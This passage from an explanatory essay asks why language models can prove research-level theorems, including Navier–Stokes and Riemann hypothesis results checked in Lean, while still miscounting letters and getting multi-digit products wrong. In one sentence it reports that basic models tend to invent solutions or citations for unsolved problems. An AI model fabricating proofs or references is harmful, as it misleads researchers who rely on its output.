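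Human arithmetic has separable parts. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* lists a patient who could no longer recall arithmetic facts but could still carry out the procedures. According to *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition*, people in the early stages of Alzheimer's disease showed various combinations of lost and preserved facts, procedures and sense of size, and none of these parts was a prerequisite for the others. Saying "he can't do arithmetic" is therefore imprecise even about a person. These cases concern sums, concepts, algebra and word problems, so they don't show whether someone can lose arithmetic and still prove theorems.

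### What mathematicians' brains have in common with everyone else's

Brain imaging gives more direct evidence about advanced mathematics. Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned 15 professional mathematicians and 15 nonmathematicians of equal academic standing. The participants heard a statement, had four seconds to think about it, and then judged whether it was true, false or meaningless. Some statements were mathematical, such as "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant", and others were about history or nature.

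The mathematicians answered 63 percent of the mathematics questions and 65 percent of the general knowledge questions correctly. The other group scored 64 percent on general knowledge but only 37 percent on mathematics, where guessing would give 33 percent. In the mathematicians, all four fields tested (algebra, analysis, topology and geometry) activated a common network on both sides of the brain, outside the classical language areas. Easy mathematical statements activated this network more than hard statements about other subjects did, so effort alone doesn't explain the result.

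The same network also responds to numbers and simple calculation, including in people who are not mathematicians. *A cortical semantic map integrates fractions and integers in the human brain* found that listening to mathematical sentences and comparing numbers activate largely the same regions. *Initial organization and progressive expansion of the math-responsive brain network* reports a similar network in children aged 5 to 8.

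So imaging separates mathematics from language but not advanced mathematics from basic number processing, and if anything it suggests that those two have a common basis. The evidence is indirect, because a region can be active in two tasks without serving the same function in both, and activity alone doesn't show that a task needs the region. Judging a statement in four seconds is also very different from finding a proof. In Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, the neuroscientist Daniel Ansari says nobody knows whether learning arithmetic prepares the brain for advanced mathematics or whether advanced mathematics changes how people do arithmetic.

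Algebra can survive the loss of number facts, even though calculation and advanced mathematics activate the same brain regions. Amalric and Dehaene describe memorized arithmetic facts as an exception, which the brain stores in linguistic form. This could explain how a person loses the facts and keeps the rest. But Varley and colleagues found no particular difficulty with multiplication across their three patients, although multiplication tables are the standard example of facts learned by heart. S.A. got 35 of 36 answers right on the tables for 7, 8 and 9. Varley and colleagues suggest that people may also store such facts as visual patterns of digits.

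### From people to models

The patients show that someone who can't do simple sums can still handle algebra or understand word problems. One well-documented case is enough to prove this, so nothing in the tasks themselves forces these abilities to fail together.

The human results give researchers a reason to look for the same separation in language models, but only tests on models can establish it. A stroke destroys tissue in one place, while a transformer's errors on sums usually come from how it learned them, so abilities that fail separately in people need not fail separately in models.

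The patient who couldn't add 2 and 3 also learned algebra before his illness, presumably when he could still add. His case shows that a person can still do algebra after losing the ability to add, but not that a person could learn algebra without ever having mastered addition. A language model that has never been reliable at arithmetic is closer to the second situation, for which these patients provide no evidence.

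## How can a model prove theorems and still get small sums wrong?

Language models have reached research mathematics without first becoming fully reliable at arithmetic. Without written working, GPT-5.5 got nearly all products of four-digit numbers right, but the leading models failed at five digits. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro, a more elaborate system from the same family, solved four or five of ten research problems.

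The model had to give each product as a single immediate answer, with no chance to correct it, while the system working on the research problems could write at length and go back over its work. This difference probably explains most of the gap in performance, though researchers have tested only parts of that explanation.

### From failed proofs to open problems

In March 2025, models that did well in contests with numerical answers were still very poor at writing proofs. Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave reasoning models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and experts graded each full solution out of 7 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 25 percent, and every other model scored below 5 percent.

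By the middle of that year, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each problem is worth 7 points. Each system scored 35 out of 42 (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

In First Proof, mathematicians test language models on problems from their own research. For the pilot in February 2026, 11 mathematicians set ten problems and allowed a week to solve them. Scientific American reported that no language model came close to solving all ten. Howlett adds that the AI companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

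*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) describes ten new problems from a broad range of fields. This time the organizers tested only publicly available models and paid experts to grade the answers. A proof counted as correct if its flaws were minor and easy to fix, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. The best entrant solved six or seven of the ten. Scores are ranges because some answers were borderline.

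These scores are not directly comparable. The gold medallists scored 35 points, or 83 percent, and the best First Proof score is 60 or 70 percent, but First Proof was much harder. The marking also differed, since Olympiad graders give points for partial solutions and the First Proof graders judged each proof as a whole.

From August 2026, the best-known results were on previously unsolved problems. OpenAI published ten such results on 1 August. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. One of the ten was in Ramsey theory, which studies patterns that must appear in any sufficiently large structure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers had not necessarily expected to see that problem solved in his lifetime.

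The Navier–Stokes proof followed in September. It shows that a smooth force applied to a fluid at rest can make the fluid's speed grow without bound in a finite time while its energy stays finite. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches. According to OpenAI, the main difficulty is that the terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity all become huge and have to cancel precisely enough to leave a smooth outside force.

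On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI classed 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the points where it equals 0) determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on one line, where a coordinate called the real part is 1/2. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove it, but Anthropic reported that the model had raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. In October OpenAI's model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic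 employee working with internal Claude models, released a proof of the full hypothesis.

### Proving without calculating

A proof can use a number without anyone knowing its value. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is a good example. Suppose someone says that 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 are all the primes there are. Multiply them together and add 1:

N = 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1

N is the product of a list of primes, plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so none of N's prime factors are on the list. For the primes up to 13, the product is 30,030 and N = 30,031 = 59 × 509. A model can write the argument correctly even if it would get this product wrong. The general proof works for any list p₁, p₂, …, pₖ, so the only specific number in it is 1.

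A proof of the Riemann hypothesis has to cover infinitely many zeros, so nobody could complete it by calculating them one at a time.

Experiments on smaller models show that a model can work well with symbols and still do arithmetic badly. Cheng and colleagues' models were better at writing a formula in letters than at evaluating it in one pass, and Merullo and colleagues' edited model kept its scores on logic tests while losing about a third of its accuracy on arithmetic. Those were school-level problems, though. The claim that the proofs of 2026 needed little calculation is an inference, and a weaker one for results with explicit constants, because a mistake in the fractions used to derive a bound such as 7/8 could make the bound wrong.

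### Catching mistakes along the way

Small slips add up in a long proof, as they do in a long list of Tower of Hanoi moves. With 99 percent accuracy per step, only about 0.004 percent of 1,000-step proofs would be flawless. But a proof can survive slips if the model finds and repairs them. Let p be the probability that a step is right, d the share of wrong steps that the model finds and repairs, and n the number of steps. Then

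chance of a flawless proof = (1 − (1 − p) × (1 − d))ⁿ

With p = 0.99, d = 0.99 and n = 1,000, the chance rises to about 90 percent. The formula assumes that steps fail independently and that repairs introduce no new mistakes, so it illustrates the effect but does not estimate its size in any real system.

A reasoning model can reread and correct its own working, and several models can check one another. Howlett reports that a basic language model tends to respond that an unsolved problem is too hard, or to invent a solution or a citation. Companies and academics therefore use other models to check its work, give it feedback and prompt it to keep going. The agents in the Navier–Stokes effort exchanged 2.7 million messages, though OpenAI does not say how many corrected a mistake.

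The second First Proof set is the nearest thing to a test of this part of the explanation. IMProofBench, built by researchers at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, had the same OpenAI model at its core as GPT-5.5 Pro, but it could draw on a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it failed to make progress. It solved six or seven problems and GPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five, so the difference could be as small as one problem. The council also added other models' knowledge and more computation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of checking.

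Different marking standards widen the contrast between proofs and arithmetic. A product with one wrong digit is wrong, but the First Proof graders could pass a proof with a small gap. Leech and colleagues report that 14 of OpenAI's October results had needed repairs by 10 October, which they regard as normal in advanced mathematics. OpenAI had withdrawn three others.

### Many attempts, and a way to choose between them

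A system that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts looks hopeless if it gets one attempt. If it makes n independent attempts and each succeeds with probability p, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.001 chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 99.995 percent. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, so their attempts are not independent and the gain from repeated attempts is smaller.

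The extra attempts are useful only if someone or something can pick out the right one. Suppose a checker accepts a correct proof with probability r and a wrong one with probability w. Among the proofs it accepts,

share that are correct = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × w)

Suppose one proof in a hundred is correct, and the checker accepts 90 percent of correct proofs (r = 0.9) and 5 percent of wrong ones (w = 0.05). Only about 15 percent of the accepted proofs are then correct, because there are so many more wrong proofs to begin with. If w = 0, every accepted proof is correct. A system that makes many attempts therefore needs a checker that almost never accepts a wrong proof.

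Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so generating many candidates and testing them makes sense. Arithmetic doesn't have this advantage, because the obvious way to check 127 × 82 is to work it out again.

The table compares the conditions for three results.

| | 127 × 82 | Average October result | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | One | Usually one | About 10,000 |
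| Tokens written | One short number | Very roughly 1 to 20 million | About 130 billion |
| Computer check of the answer | None | Lean, for 42 percent of results | Lean |

The public also sees mostly the sums that models get wrong and the proofs they get right, because those are the ones that people share and companies publish. OpenAI's 372 October results came from about 4,000 problems, so the model produced nothing to publish on roughly nine in ten. In September the company set its agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem and a few others, and more than half of the 300 billion tokens they wrote went to problems other than Navier–Stokes. A success rate of one in ten would be poor for multiplication, but it is remarkable for open research problems.

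### What a proof checker adds

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which every statement has an exact form. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results by fixed rules. It would reject 127 × 82 = 10,314 just as it would reject a faulty step in a proof about fluids. A model may make many mistakes while writing a Lean proof, but a proof that passes the kernel's check contains none of them.

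Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean. If someone defined "prime" to include 1, Lean could correctly verify a proof of a theorem about "primes", but the theorem would not be about primes in the usual sense.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people deal with this. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many to read. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, the volunteers who maintain and use the language certified it after four checks:

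1. The statement is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's version and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

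Two of those checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that any malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

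All this explains more about why people can trust the result than about how a model found it. After the Navier–Stokes agents had their proof, a different model, GPT-6 Astra, spent 17 hours translating it into Lean and verifying it. Quanta Magazine reports that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. OpenAI does not mention the agents using Lean during the search. Unless they did, they must have caught their mistakes mostly by other means.

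A checked proof may also explain very little to the people who rely on it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects the October results to be most fruitful once mathematicians understand the ideas in them, and he wants human understanding to remain central to the work.

### Are models best at counterexamples?

If models succeed by proposing many candidates and testing them, they might be especially good at finding counterexamples, since a single object is often easier to test than a general argument. Most of their famous results up to August 2026 fitted that idea, though Gowers noted at the time that models could also prove difficult general statements.

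He argues that anyone who thinks models are especially good at finding counterexamples must also explain why they would suit that kind of problem. He suggests telling a counterexample from a general theorem by looking at what the mathematician has to work on. By this test, Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes is general, because the work concerns an arbitrary large number and the threshold beyond which the theorem holds is secondary. The Riemann hypothesis is also general. The Navier–Stokes result looks like a counterexample, because the work lies in constructing one flow that breaks down.

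Counts made since August do not support the idea that AI is especially good at finding counterexamples. Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues classed 78 of the 372 October results, or 21 percent, as counterexamples.

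Both counts cover October, so they probably overlap and are not independent evidence. Djbinder's comparison with human results is more informative because it partly accounts for how many conjectures are false, though people and models may have chosen different problems. The counterexamples Gowers had in mind were also the most famous results, which are a poor guide to what models usually do.

Gowers also reasoned that models could not yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because their speed would then have led to many results. Eight weeks later, a model did produce a large number of results, but it still failed on most of the problems it tried.

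Howlett reports that on the second First Proof set, models were particularly good at finding obscure references and at trying familiar techniques over and over. In one case, a model carried through a strategy that the problem's authors had thought of but found too tedious to pursue. These observations are consistent with the explanation that models succeed by working at length and making many attempts, but they come from ten problems.

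### The model or the whole system?

The model deserves more credit for some results than for others. For Navier–Stokes, people and software around the model did a great deal. OpenAI's researchers gave different groups of agents different versions of the problem, some to prove and others to disprove. Nearly 100 agents then settled a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. In response, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They used Codex, the company's coding tool, to combine the best ideas from different groups, and they switched to a further-trained version of the model partway through. The group that found the proof had received this kind of guidance. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a cost in the "millions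 of dollars".

*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computing effort at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues convert very roughly to between $100 and $1,000 per result. Large teams of agents are therefore not essential for solving open problems. The bound of 7/8 on the zeta function's zeros was an exception because OpenAI obtained it outside its standard procedure.

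Even the term "a single agent" can be misleading. Howlett describes GPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in one framework whose details are not public. A person and a model also worked together on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose which two ideas to combine and in what setting, and Claude then supplied much of the technical argument.

However, the surrounding system's checking and selection work only if the model proposes good steps often enough. Ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10^50 different sequences, so 130 billion tokens of random text would have essentially no chance of containing a particular ten-token line of a proof. In the formula for repeated attempts, if p is 0, the chance of success stays at 0 however large n is.

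To measure more exactly how much each part contributes, researchers would have to give the same model the same problems while removing the other agents, the code or the feedback one at a time. They could also ask that model for immediate answers to sums. Without such a test on the systems behind the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs, researchers can't rule out that those models are much better at sums than GPT-5.2 was.

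## What do counting and arithmetic failures show about whether models reason?

When a model can prove a theorem but gets a multiplication wrong, people tend to discount one result or the other. Some take the error as a sign that the proof was imitation. Others blame the test for the error, or assume that a system that can prove theorems will get easier mathematics right.

### The argument from multiplication

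In *“Math is hard” — if you are an LLM* (2023), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, bases his argument on MathGLM, a model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. He reports that it got 85 percent of five-digit multiplication problems right, compared with 5 percent for ChatGPT, and that it did worse as the numbers got longer. A pocket calculator would get them all right. Marcus concludes that such models generalize from examples similar to those they were trained on, and never reach "a complete, abstract, reliable representation of what multiplication is".

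The idea predates language models. In the early 1990s, Marcus and Steven Pinker argued that children learn irregular past tenses such as "sang" partly by similarity to other verbs, but form regular ones such as "walked" by a rule that works for any verb. A rule for multiplication would likewise work for any two numbers.

As an argument about reasoning, it has four steps:

1. A system that understands multiplication can multiply any two numbers reliably.
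2. Language models cannot do this.
3. So language models do not understand multiplication.
4. A system that does not understand so basic a concept can only be imitating when it succeeds at harder mathematics.

Marcus argued for the first three. Anyone who cites a wrong product as evidence against a proof also needs the fourth.

Whether step 2 is true depends on the model and the conditions. GPT-5.5 got nearly all four-digit products right without written working, and GPT-5 did almost as well on much longer numbers when it could write at length, so "never" was too strong. But Wei's transformers failed on larger grids, which suggests Marcus may still be right that training rarely produces a procedure that works at every length.

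Reliable calculation is neither necessary for understanding multiplication nor enough to show it. Most people who understand multiplication could not work out 47,323 × 19,223 in their heads, and a calculator that gets it right every time cannot prove any theorem about products.

### Does proving things about numbers require reliable sums?

The fourth step assumes that calculating a product and proving something about products depend on the same concept. But consider a proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd:

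(2a + 1) × (2b + 1) = 2 × (2ab + a + b) + 1

The proof that the product of two odd numbers is odd relies on a law for multiplying out brackets, which holds for all numbers, and requires almost no knowledge of the times tables. Someone who follows it can tell that 47,323 × 19,223 is odd even if they would get the product wrong.

Hittmair-Delazer and colleagues studied a patient who could not add 2 and 3 but could still do algebra, which shows that an adult can reason about numbers without calculating reliably. But they did not test him on proving theorems, and he had learned arithmetic before his illness.

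"Imitation" also needs a clear meaning. A model cannot have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data if no proof existed, and a text that only looks like a proof cannot pass a proof checker. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) quotes a definition of proof that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert and does not mention who or what wrote the proof. It defines a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B".

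The remaining possibility is that models recombine known techniques, which they clearly do, but so do mathematicians. In May 2026 an OpenAI model settled the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry, by connecting two areas of mathematics in a new way. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called that kind of connection creative. She also compared it with the output of EURISKO, a decades-old program that generated hundreds of combinations of ideas. Most were junk, and a person had to pick out the interesting ones. Mitchell said she did not know how many wrong paths the new model had taken or how it had recognized the right one.

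### What Marcus argues now

Marcus (2026) makes a more recent case, which does not depend on multiplication, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*. He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but argues that current AI could not have achieved it alone. Alpöge guided the work over several months. The proof also relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which has more than two million lines of code that people had built up over years. Marcus compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue beating Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he regards as an amazing feat that did not generalize to much else.

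Marcus (2026) had been less definite in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, he wrote that the new system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or just a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no wider relevance.

This is a better argument than the one from multiplication, because it looks at how the successes came about. It also fits his 2023 remark that a hybrid of language models and other software might work. But he added that language models on their own "remain stuck", which has turned out to be wrong in mathematics. OpenAI reported that its model won Olympiad gold in 2025 under the same rules as the human contestants, with no tools or internet access, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025).

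The unit distance result is further evidence. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, Marcus quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who thought the main technical news was that the model found the counterexample by chain of thought, without the elaborate software that most such systems use. Mathematicians then extracted the argument from a long transcript and rewrote it.

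Marcus fairly objected in the same post that OpenAI had provided "a numerator but not a denominator", meaning that it had reported a success without the number of attempts. For the October results the denominator is now known, since the 372 problems came from about 4,000. We still don't know whether the same methods will work in fields where no program can check the answer, but that is a separate question from whether models reason in mathematics.

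### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, what a system can do, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks when their odd failures reflect a deep difference from people and when they are only superficial. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. A student can perform well in an exam without competence by cheating, or perform badly because of panic despite knowing the material.

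Millière and Rathkopf describe two kinds of human-centred bias in how people judge models. One is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence. A competent model may still fail because the test demands an unrelated skill, because the model has too little computation available, or because one process in the network interferes with another. For example, small networks trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) can develop a general method and still give wrong answers, because memorized answers interfere until later training removes them.

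The other bias is to dismiss a method because people do not use it. A model that adds by turning dials is not incompetent just because children learn to add in columns. Millière and Rathkopf judge a method by whether it is general, so a huge table of memorized sums would not count as competence at addition. The "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues found is a borderline case, since it handles many sums the model has not memorized but fails on others.

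Critics can also judge models against an inflated idea of what people can do. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls this "anthropofabulation". For example, a critic might conclude that a model does not understand multiplication because it got a five-digit product wrong when it had to answer at once, though few people could pass that test.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that one success does not establish a capacity and one failure does not disprove it. But some failures are much stronger evidence than others. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows why. If R means that a model can reason about a kind of problem, and F is a failure, then

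odds of R after F = odds of R before × (probability of F if R is true ÷ probability of F if R is false)

Leading models that have to answer immediately get five-digit multiplication wrong whether or not they can reason. The probability of failure is close to 1 in either case, so failing is almost no evidence about whether a model can reason. An easy word problem, with plenty of room to work, is a better test. Suppose a model would get it wrong 10 percent of the time if it could reason and 60 percent of the time if it could not. With these invented figures, a single failure would lower the probability that the model can reason from 50 to about 14 percent.

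### Are the failures only artefacts?

People who defend the models often argue as follows:

1. Models miscount and miscalculate because tokens hide the letters and digits, or because they have to answer at once.
2. Neither cause has anything to do with reasoning.
3. So these failures say little about whether models reason.

The first premise is true of many errors, but not all. Being unable to see individual letters cannot explain why Llama 3.2 3B counted 14 apples instead of ten. The reasoning version of GPT-5.2 often misjudged a short string of brackets even when it could work through the problem before answering.

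The second premise depends on what the test is meant to measure, as in a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf describe. Webb and colleagues found that language models did at least as well as the average person on letter analogies, such as working out that if ABC becomes ABE, MNO becomes MNQ. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was shuffled, and took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces models to count letters to find their positions, which they do badly without a programming tool.

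People also have to keep track of positions in a shuffled alphabet, but they have less trouble doing so, especially if they can look back at the letters. Millière and Rathkopf think this difference could explain the gap. Difficulty with counting is an irrelevant obstacle in a test of analogies, although it is what a test of counting is meant to measure. They suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that normally produce its successes, or from somewhere else. Answering that usually means looking inside the network.

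A fair test has to remove the obstacle without doing the task for the model. Printing a number next to each letter of the shuffled alphabet would spare the model the counting but leave it to solve the analogy. A program that also worked out the replacement letter would be solving part of the analogy. Similarly, a calculator is fair help in a test of setting up word problems, but not in a test of arithmetic, because it would do all the arithmetic being tested.

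Unnoticed help can be just as misleading. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine about Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who answered sums such as 14 + 12 by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner or when the questioner did not know the answer, because he had been reading people's faces.

Models sometimes reason badly about easy problems even when the test is fair. The 2024 models that subtracted the five smaller kiwis from Oliver's total had room to write out their working and did the sums correctly, so their mistake was in the reasoning.

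Counting and reasoning can also be hard to separate in practice. A long argument may require the model to keep track of which cases it has covered. Small models given larger numbers used worse methods and made more arithmetic errors.

### From theorems back to sums

An opposite argument starts from the successes:

1. Proving theorems is harder than simple arithmetic.
2. A system that can do a harder task can do an easier one.
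3. So a system that proves theorems can be trusted with simple arithmetic.

This kind of inference works well for people. Mercier (2026) found that participants could accurately predict how well another person would do at arithmetic from information about that person. But according to Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argues that the inference does not carry over to machines. A person who can do one intellectually demanding task can probably do many others, while a machine may be able to do only that one.

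"Harder" here means harder for people. For a model, how hard a task is depends on what it saw in training and how many steps it can take. Bhatia's puzzle model solved nearly every scrambled board, but when Bhatia gave it a board that was already solved, it made a few moves and lost instead of ending the game. A proof that a model can write over many pages may be easier for it than a multiplication problem it has to answer without intermediate steps.

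The argument also overlooks why people trust the proofs. Mathematicians accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis mainly because several independent programs checked it, not because of the model's reputation. If the same model adds up a company's payroll, the total goes unchecked unless someone arranges a check.

A model that proves theorems may well be excellent at arithmetic, particularly if it can write out its working or use a calculator. Testing its arithmetic under the conditions in which people will use the model would show whether it is.

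### Mitchell's jagged intelligence

O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the term "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in 2024. The term was probably inspired by a 2023 paper that described a "jagged technological frontier" between what AI can and cannot do.

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, explains the idea in detail in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026). She contrasts models' gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad with their mistakes on primary-school problems, including the one about kiwis. She writes that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills, but in AI it does not. She cites Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people".

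Mitchell suggests that the inconsistency comes from limits built into networks trained to mimic human language. She concludes that whatever internal models of the world these networks have "are not like ours", which is more cautious than saying that the systems cannot reason. She also says that benchmark scores are a poor guide to how a system will do elsewhere, so researchers should vary the questions and run control experiments, as psychologists do with babies and animals.

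One reply is that the jaggedness comes from gaps in training rather than a built-in limit. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) propose that current AI lacks mental functions that shape what people do but are hard to infer from their behaviour. One of these is metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. A textbook solution, for example, rarely shows where its author noticed a mistake. If Mineault and colleagues are right, better training data could make models' abilities more even. Bhatia's puzzle model failed because of a gap in its training, but no one has shown that such gaps explain most failures of large models.

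Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the idea that all minds can be ranked on a single line from less to more intelligent. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. On that view, a silly mistake is not a reason to rank a system below a child, nor is a proof a reason to rank it above a mathematician in everything.

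Mitchell's claim about prediction is also too strong if it means that skills are unrelated across models. Ilić and Gignac found that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. The claim is better supported for specific skills in models of similar strength. For example, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ widely in how far they can count.

### Do developers just patch the famous failures?

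Sceptics object that a right answer to a famous question proves little, because developers fix each embarrassing example once it has spread. But a February 2025 post, *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, argued that failures Marcus listed were already out of date. Both complaints can be justified, because a model can learn the answer to one question and also get better at the whole task.

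New versions of the question help to tell these apart. Consider

patching gap = accuracy on the famous example − accuracy on new examples of the same difficulty

The gap will be large if a model has learned only the famous answer, and close to zero if it has learned the skill.

Letter counting shows signs of such a gap. Models that counted correctly in "strawberry" failed on "cranberry" or on made-up words, though these are scattered examples. Similarly, Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

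Patching is unlikely to explain the models' success at multiplication, because there are too many pairs of four-digit numbers to fix one at a time, and the best models got nearly all of a sample right. It is even less likely to explain success on open problems in research mathematics, which have no known answers to patch in.

Patching would also leave obscure failures unfixed, and models did continue to miscount long rows of identical letters. With reasoning off, Claude Opus even became much worse at counting them after version 4.6.

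### Medals and clocks in public reports

Reports for the public now often contrast Olympiad medals with simple mistakes. The most official example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. According to the summary in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), leading systems reached gold-medal level on Olympiad questions in 2025 but still fail at "some seemingly simple tasks". The summary therefore calls performance "jagged", but stresses that abilities in mathematics and programming are improving rapidly. One of these simple tasks is counting objects in images, according to BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains*.

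Other reports use clocks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* does so to illustrate jagged intelligence, and ScienceBlog's *2026 Report* (2026) adds that AI reads an analogue clock correctly about half the time, which it says a coin flip could match. That comparison is wrong, because a clock face shows 720 different times to the minute, so a random guess would be right about 0.14 percent of the time. The article concludes that the boundary of what AI can do follows no logic that anyone can comfortably explain. That is also too pessimistic, at least for arithmetic, where models do worse as the number of digits increases and better when they can write out their working.

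Reading clocks and counting objects in photographs are also poor comparisons for solving Olympiad problems, which models can read as text. A model may misread a clock because it cannot locate the hands precisely, and such an error is weak evidence about its arithmetic and even weaker evidence about its reasoning.

The New York Times article *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) draws an economic conclusion instead. It reports researchers' view that AI is a different kind of thing from human intelligence, and that its particular strengths can help predict which jobs it will affect. Entry-level programmers have reason to worry, but the effect on other work is less clear. This is a sensible use of the contrast, because it focuses on what a system can do at a given task rather than how intelligent it is overall.

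### The cost of each mistake

People who treat simple errors as proof that models cannot reason may overlook abilities that matter for safety. Schneier (2026), in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, wrote in August that models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". He based this on their research results, which he called stunning, yet OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. A judgement based on miscounted letters would have been a much worse guide to what they could do.

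The same article mentions two AI-produced results in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes, that Anthropic published in July 2026. If a bank's security team had decided that a system that cannot count the r's in "cranberry" poses no threat to encryption, the team would have had no reason to follow that research or to plan for replacing a weakened code.

The opposite mistake is to let a model do calculations that nobody checks because it is good at advanced mathematics. Suppose it gets each calculation right 99.5 percent of the time, and a financial report contains 200 of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that every figure is right is

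0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

So nearly two reports in three would contain at least one wrong number. Such errors can be hard to spot, since Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only about 1 percent on average. Recalculating the figures with ordinary software would catch these errors with almost no effort, but not cases where the model had set up the wrong calculation.

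## How should a claim about mathematical ability be tested and worded?

Sato proposes measuring a model's zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which it answers every instance correctly. Anyone who relies on a model's arithmetic without checking it needs to know this limit, and they can't get it from an average score.

### The zero-error horizon

The measure applies to one model, one kind of problem and one exact prompt. By definition the model always picks its most probable token, so the same question always gets the same answer. Let Tₙ be the set of all problems of size n or smaller, and C the set of problems that the model answers correctly. Then

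zero-error horizon = the largest n for which every problem in Tₙ is also in C

For multiplication, Sato defines the size of a × b as the larger of the two numbers. A horizon of 126 means the model got all 126 × 126 = 15,876 products of numbers from 1 to 126 right, and at least one product involving 127 wrong.

The table shows Sato's results for the December 2025 version of GPT-5.2, which had to answer at once and without tools.

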